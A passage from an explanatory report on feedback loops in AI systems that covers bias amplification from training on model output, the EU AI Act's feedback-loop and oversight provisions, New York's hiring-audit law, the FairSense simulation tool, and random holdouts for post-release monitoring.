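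In the chain of classifiers, curated batches reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets. They didn't help with FairFace, because the first generator had produced so few faces from the smaller groups. In the chain of generators, curating the generators' batches worked better than curating the classifiers', although it sometimes lowered accuracy. The method also requires knowing each example's group. Because it selects minority examples more often, they may pass through more generations of copying and accumulate more errors.

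### Tests on newer language models

The measurements from GPT-2 and small image classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, though the bound still applies. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer but small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They had it complete the openings of such biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. A score for how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Existing associations strengthened, such as those linking women with nursing and men with professorships.

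The researchers conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures of quality show much damage. The first round supports this, since the bias score rose to 15.8 while results on a general-knowledge test barely changed. But by the fifth round, the test result had fallen from 42 to 32 percent, where guessing would give 25. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The bias score rose to 18.8 in two rounds but was back at 13.5 after five, when the model did no better than guessing on the test. This drop suggests that a model may lose its stereotypes along with most of its knowledge.

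Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, provide a better comparison, using a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote continuations of news articles, and the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning articles each round to imitate users leaving. After three rounds of training on its own output, a classifier labeled 71 percent of its continuations right-leaning, up from 56 percent. When the researchers trained it on human-written articles instead, with the same shift in users, the share reached only 60 percent, so about three-quarters of the rise came from the model's own text. The difference was smaller when they restarted from the original model each round, with 65 percent for training on model output and 61 percent for human-written articles.

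Generating several answers to each prompt and keeping those that read well and matched the prompt's political leaning reduced the drift. In mathematics, the accuracy gap between easy and hard questions shrank under the feedback loop, so such a loop can reduce one disparity while increasing another.

Other experiments found no general tendency towards more bias. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as prompts, without retraining it. One measure of gender bias rose by 36 percent when it started low and fell by 26 percent when it started high. They infer that the model returns to its own level of bias from any starting point, but after three rounds the run that started high was still at 0.20 and the one that started low was at 0.11. *Would Deep Generative Models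 Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) replaced growing shares of real training images with generated ones and found no consistent increase in bias by gender, ethnicity, age or skin tone.

### How much human data remains

Human data can slow both problems. When Wyllie and colleagues made half of each generation's training data human, collapse was much slower. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that keeping data from earlier rounds slowed the political drift. In an early study of language models, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf found that fresh data slowed but did not stop the loss of diversity.

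Preventing model collapse may not stop a stereotype from growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2's right-leaning bias kept increasing even when they limited collapse, and they traced the two problems to different parts of the network. Their 2024 draft had reported that keeping or accumulating real data dealt with both, so the evidence is unsettled.

The web today contains a far larger share of human text than the training data in the harshest experiments. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35 percent of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. If 35 percent of the text added to a training set were AI text, all from one model, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about 1.5δ instead of 5δ. In the example of a changing society, the dataset would have to grow about threefold,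 instead of 32-fold, to halve the old excess. Most of the distortion would then come from each model's own departure from its data, as it did with the photos of cooks.

These figures are only a rough guide, because developers also generate training text deliberately and people choose which outputs to post. According to research summarised in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), this selection can have a stronger, weaker or opposite effect when several models learn from one another's output.

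Evidence from the web and from released models doesn't isolate the effect of training on earlier models' output either. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, which suggests narrower content but doesn't measure bias against any group. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with US workforce data. The models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and the gap was largest in occupations with nearly equal numbers of men and women. Models that favor the most likely answer would produce that pattern, but other faults could too, and the four generations differ in other ways besides how much AI-made material they were trained on.

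Developers could train on less AI text by favouring well-connected websites. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central sites, compared with 27.5 percent from the least central. But the least central sites include those of small businesses and local organisations, as well as personal pages. Excluding them would also discard a great deal of human writing that the central sites may not replace.

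## Legal duties and advance tests aimed at feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, addresses feedback loops by name. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and some police work. The rule on feedback loops, Article 15(4), covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release (official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect what the system later takes in, or reduce it "as far as possible", and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

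The article doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable or how to test for a feedback loop. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

### A frozen model that its developer replaces every year

Many models don't learn while in use. A lender might train a model, leave it unchanged for a year and then replace it with one trained on newer loans. On a plain reading, Article 15(4) doesn't cover this lender, because neither model learns after release. The Act's preamble supports that reading, since it describes adaptiveness as a system's ability to change while in use. But the rule could also be read as applying to the whole system, which continues to learn through yearly retraining. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

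Article 10 fills much of the gap. It covers the training data of every high-risk model and requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. A lender that trains a new model on its predecessor's decisions would therefore have to examine those data. But a model can also change its own inputs without being retrained, for example if rejected applicants' credit scores fall. A developer checking the training data before release would catch that only if they thought to look for it.

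Older systems may fall outside both articles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts systems released before the high-risk duties begin, unless the developer later makes a significant change to their design. Neither the exemption nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining. A vendor could release a hiring model just before the deadline and retrain it every year on newer data without changing its design. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, the vendor could keep a feedback loop running indefinitely without coming under either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

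### What applies in December 2026

The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Provision | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Limited ban on predicting individual crime | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4a | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 10, 14 and 15, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties on training data, human oversight and feedback loops | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
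| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |

Nobody yet has to comply with the rule on feedback loops. Article 4a, the only provision on loops that already applies, allows but does not require organisations to process data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This removes an obstacle, because a lender can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. However, the lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which could make it harder to check whether the gap returns after later retraining.

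European non-discrimination law covers indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that such cases are hard to prove. A bank's customer sees only their own rejection, so they can't tell whether the software rejects a disproportionate share of women. The bank can also defend the practice if it has an objective and reasonable justification. In a feedback loop, that justification might rest on repayment records that the bank's own earlier decisions distorted.

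### Human oversight and the ban on predicting crime

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, spot anomalies and override any output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

These powers mostly help with the case at hand. A loan officer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that the gap in approval rates has grown from 10 to 14 points over four years. Overrides also affect the next model's training data, and simulations by Bauer, Heigl and colleagues suggested that they sometimes make it worse. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure that effect.

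The ban in Article 5(1)(d) covers only systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, according to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

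The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen unless police use location data to profile a person, according to a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, so software like PredPol's would be legal under this article. Article 15(4), the EU's rule on feedback loops, probably wouldn't apply to it either, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses doesn't include forecasting crime by place. The rule seems to miss the best-known example of a feedback loop. This gap matters because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports, several member states have adopted predictive policing.

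### Passing New York's audit every year

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, and the employer publishes them. The law sets no minimum ratio, though federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Auditors don't have to examine the training data or compare the results with those from earlier years.

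In an invented example, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a firm in the first year. The firm's model recommends 50 percent of A and 42 percent of B. People from B hear that their chances are worse, and each year a fifth fewer of them apply. The firm retrains the model annually, but both recommendation rates and the number of applicants from A stay the same.

| Year | Applicants from B | Recommended from B | Impact ratio | B's share of all recommended |
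|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 420 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 2 | 800 | 336 | 0.84 | 40% |
| 3 | 640 | 269 | 0.84 | 35% |
| 4 | 512 | 215 | 0.84 | 30% |

The software passes all four audits while the number of people it recommends from group B falls by almost half. If the firm trains each new model on recent hires, group B's share of the training data also shrinks. The impact ratio doesn't capture this decline because it compares only people who applied. A ratio that fell from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.87 and 0.83 would also pass every audit.

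Employers must publish the number of applicants in each group, so anyone who compared four years of audits could spot the decline, though it would be harder to see in data pooled across employers.

The law places these duties on employers, but a vendor often trains the model. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, could give vendors more reason to monitor their models. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform without success, and alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, the judge let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make the vendor liable under federal discrimination law. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

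### FairSense: simulating the loop before release

An audit can find a gap only once it exists. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding feedback loops while developers are still designing a system. The developers supply a list of possible designs, a measure of unfairness and a model of the environment, which consists of data on people or places and a partly random rule for how decisions change them. In the lending example, a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 16 to 40 points, and a repayment raises it by 8 to 20.

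FairSense simulates each combination of settings many times, because chance makes the runs differ. For each run, it calculates how much unfairness grew after the first step. If the gap in approval rates is 4, 6, 9 and 7 points over four steps, the maximum increase is 9 − 4 = 5 points. The average gap is 6.5 points, so the average increase is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 points. A regression then estimates how much of the variation between combinations each setting explains.

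She and colleagues tried this on three systems.

| System | Combinations | Average change in unfairness | Most influential setting | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by 3.2 points | The rule for approving loans | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.3% to 2.9% | The type of model | 97% |
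| Predictive policing | 105 | Inequality in hot spots between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

The opioid scores warn doctors about patients' risk of addiction. In the simulated loop, a patient with a high score gets too little pain medication and visits more doctors, which raises the score further. A model that combined many decision trees widened the gap between men and women more than a neural network did. The score at which doctors cut back prescriptions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in that gap, so a developer who is worried about it should focus on the choice of model.

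More surprisingly, unfairness in lending grew less under a rule that maximised the bank's profit than under one that gave an equal chance of a loan to applicants of each race who would repay. A likely reason is that the equal-chance rule lends to more people in the group with lower credit scores, whose scores fall further if they default.

But FairSense's two main measures subtract the initial gap. If the gap grows from 30 to 31 points under one rule and from 10 to 18 under another, the first rule looks better, even though its gap is always larger. The measures can therefore detect a growing gap, but not the entrenchment of an old one. Developers can use other measures instead, and a lender with a history of discrimination probably should.

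In the policing case, the researchers varied the share of crimes that officers discovered from 80 to 100 percent in hot spots and from 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. Discovering more crime elsewhere made the distribution of hot spots more equal, while discovering more in hot spots made it less equal. The rate in hot spots explained only about 5 percent of the variation, partly because its range was narrower, but even per percentage point, the rate elsewhere had nearly three times the effect. A developer who enters too narrow a range for a setting in FairSense could therefore wrongly conclude that the setting is unimportant. The settings that treated districts most equally also led police to discover fewer crimes.

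She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real systems. A full check would have required deploying every version, including harmful ones. They note that the lending and policing results agree with earlier theoretical work, including the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. This is weak support, because they based their environment models partly on that work.

Even so, a simulation like this could help a developer comply with Article 15(4). To argue that it has reduced a loop "as far as possible", a developer needs to compare its design with the alternatives, which FairSense does. The comparison need not take long. Simulating all 768 lending combinations took 2.3 hours, and a sample of 33 gave a similar ranking in six minutes. The policing simulations took much longer, about five days for the full set.

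### Holding out a random share of decisions

The Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the European Union's 2026 amendments give the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan the monitoring. One option is to make a small random share of decisions without following the model. A lender might approve a random 2 percent of applicants regardless of their scores, perhaps with a cap on loan size, and record who repays. Because they are chosen at random, these borrowers represent all applicants, including those the model would reject.

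The lender can then compare predicted and actual repayment for each group after every retraining. If the model predicts that 55 percent of minority borrowers in the holdout will repay and 70 percent do, it is underestimating them. If the error grows from one model to the next, a feedback loop may be the cause. The lender should keep some of these loans out of the training data, since a model tends to look too accurate on cases it has learned from.

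A holdout takes longer to produce useful data on small groups. With 10,000 applicants a year, a 2 percent holdout contains 200 loans. If 40 of them go to minority applicants, the margin of error on a 70 percent repayment rate is about 14 percentage points, so the lender could barely detect a 15-point error from one year of data. Four years of data would halve the margin, but the lender would have retrained the model several times by then. The lender could select more minority applicants for the holdout, but giving one group better odds of a loan might itself be illegal.

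A holdout also covers only people who apply, so in the hiring example it would miss the decline in applicants from group B. It also can't show that earlier models helped cause some of the defaults, because the current model's low estimates will match those defaults. A simulation can include both effects, but only if the developers think of them and make reasonable guesses about their size.

Observations from a running system can improve those guesses, as She and colleagues suggest. In policing, the most important number to check would be the share of crimes that police discover outside hot spots. A department could send a few patrols to randomly chosen areas each day and count the crimes they find. It would still need a separate estimate of total crime in those areas, for example from a survey of victims, because patrol records omit the crimes officers missed.
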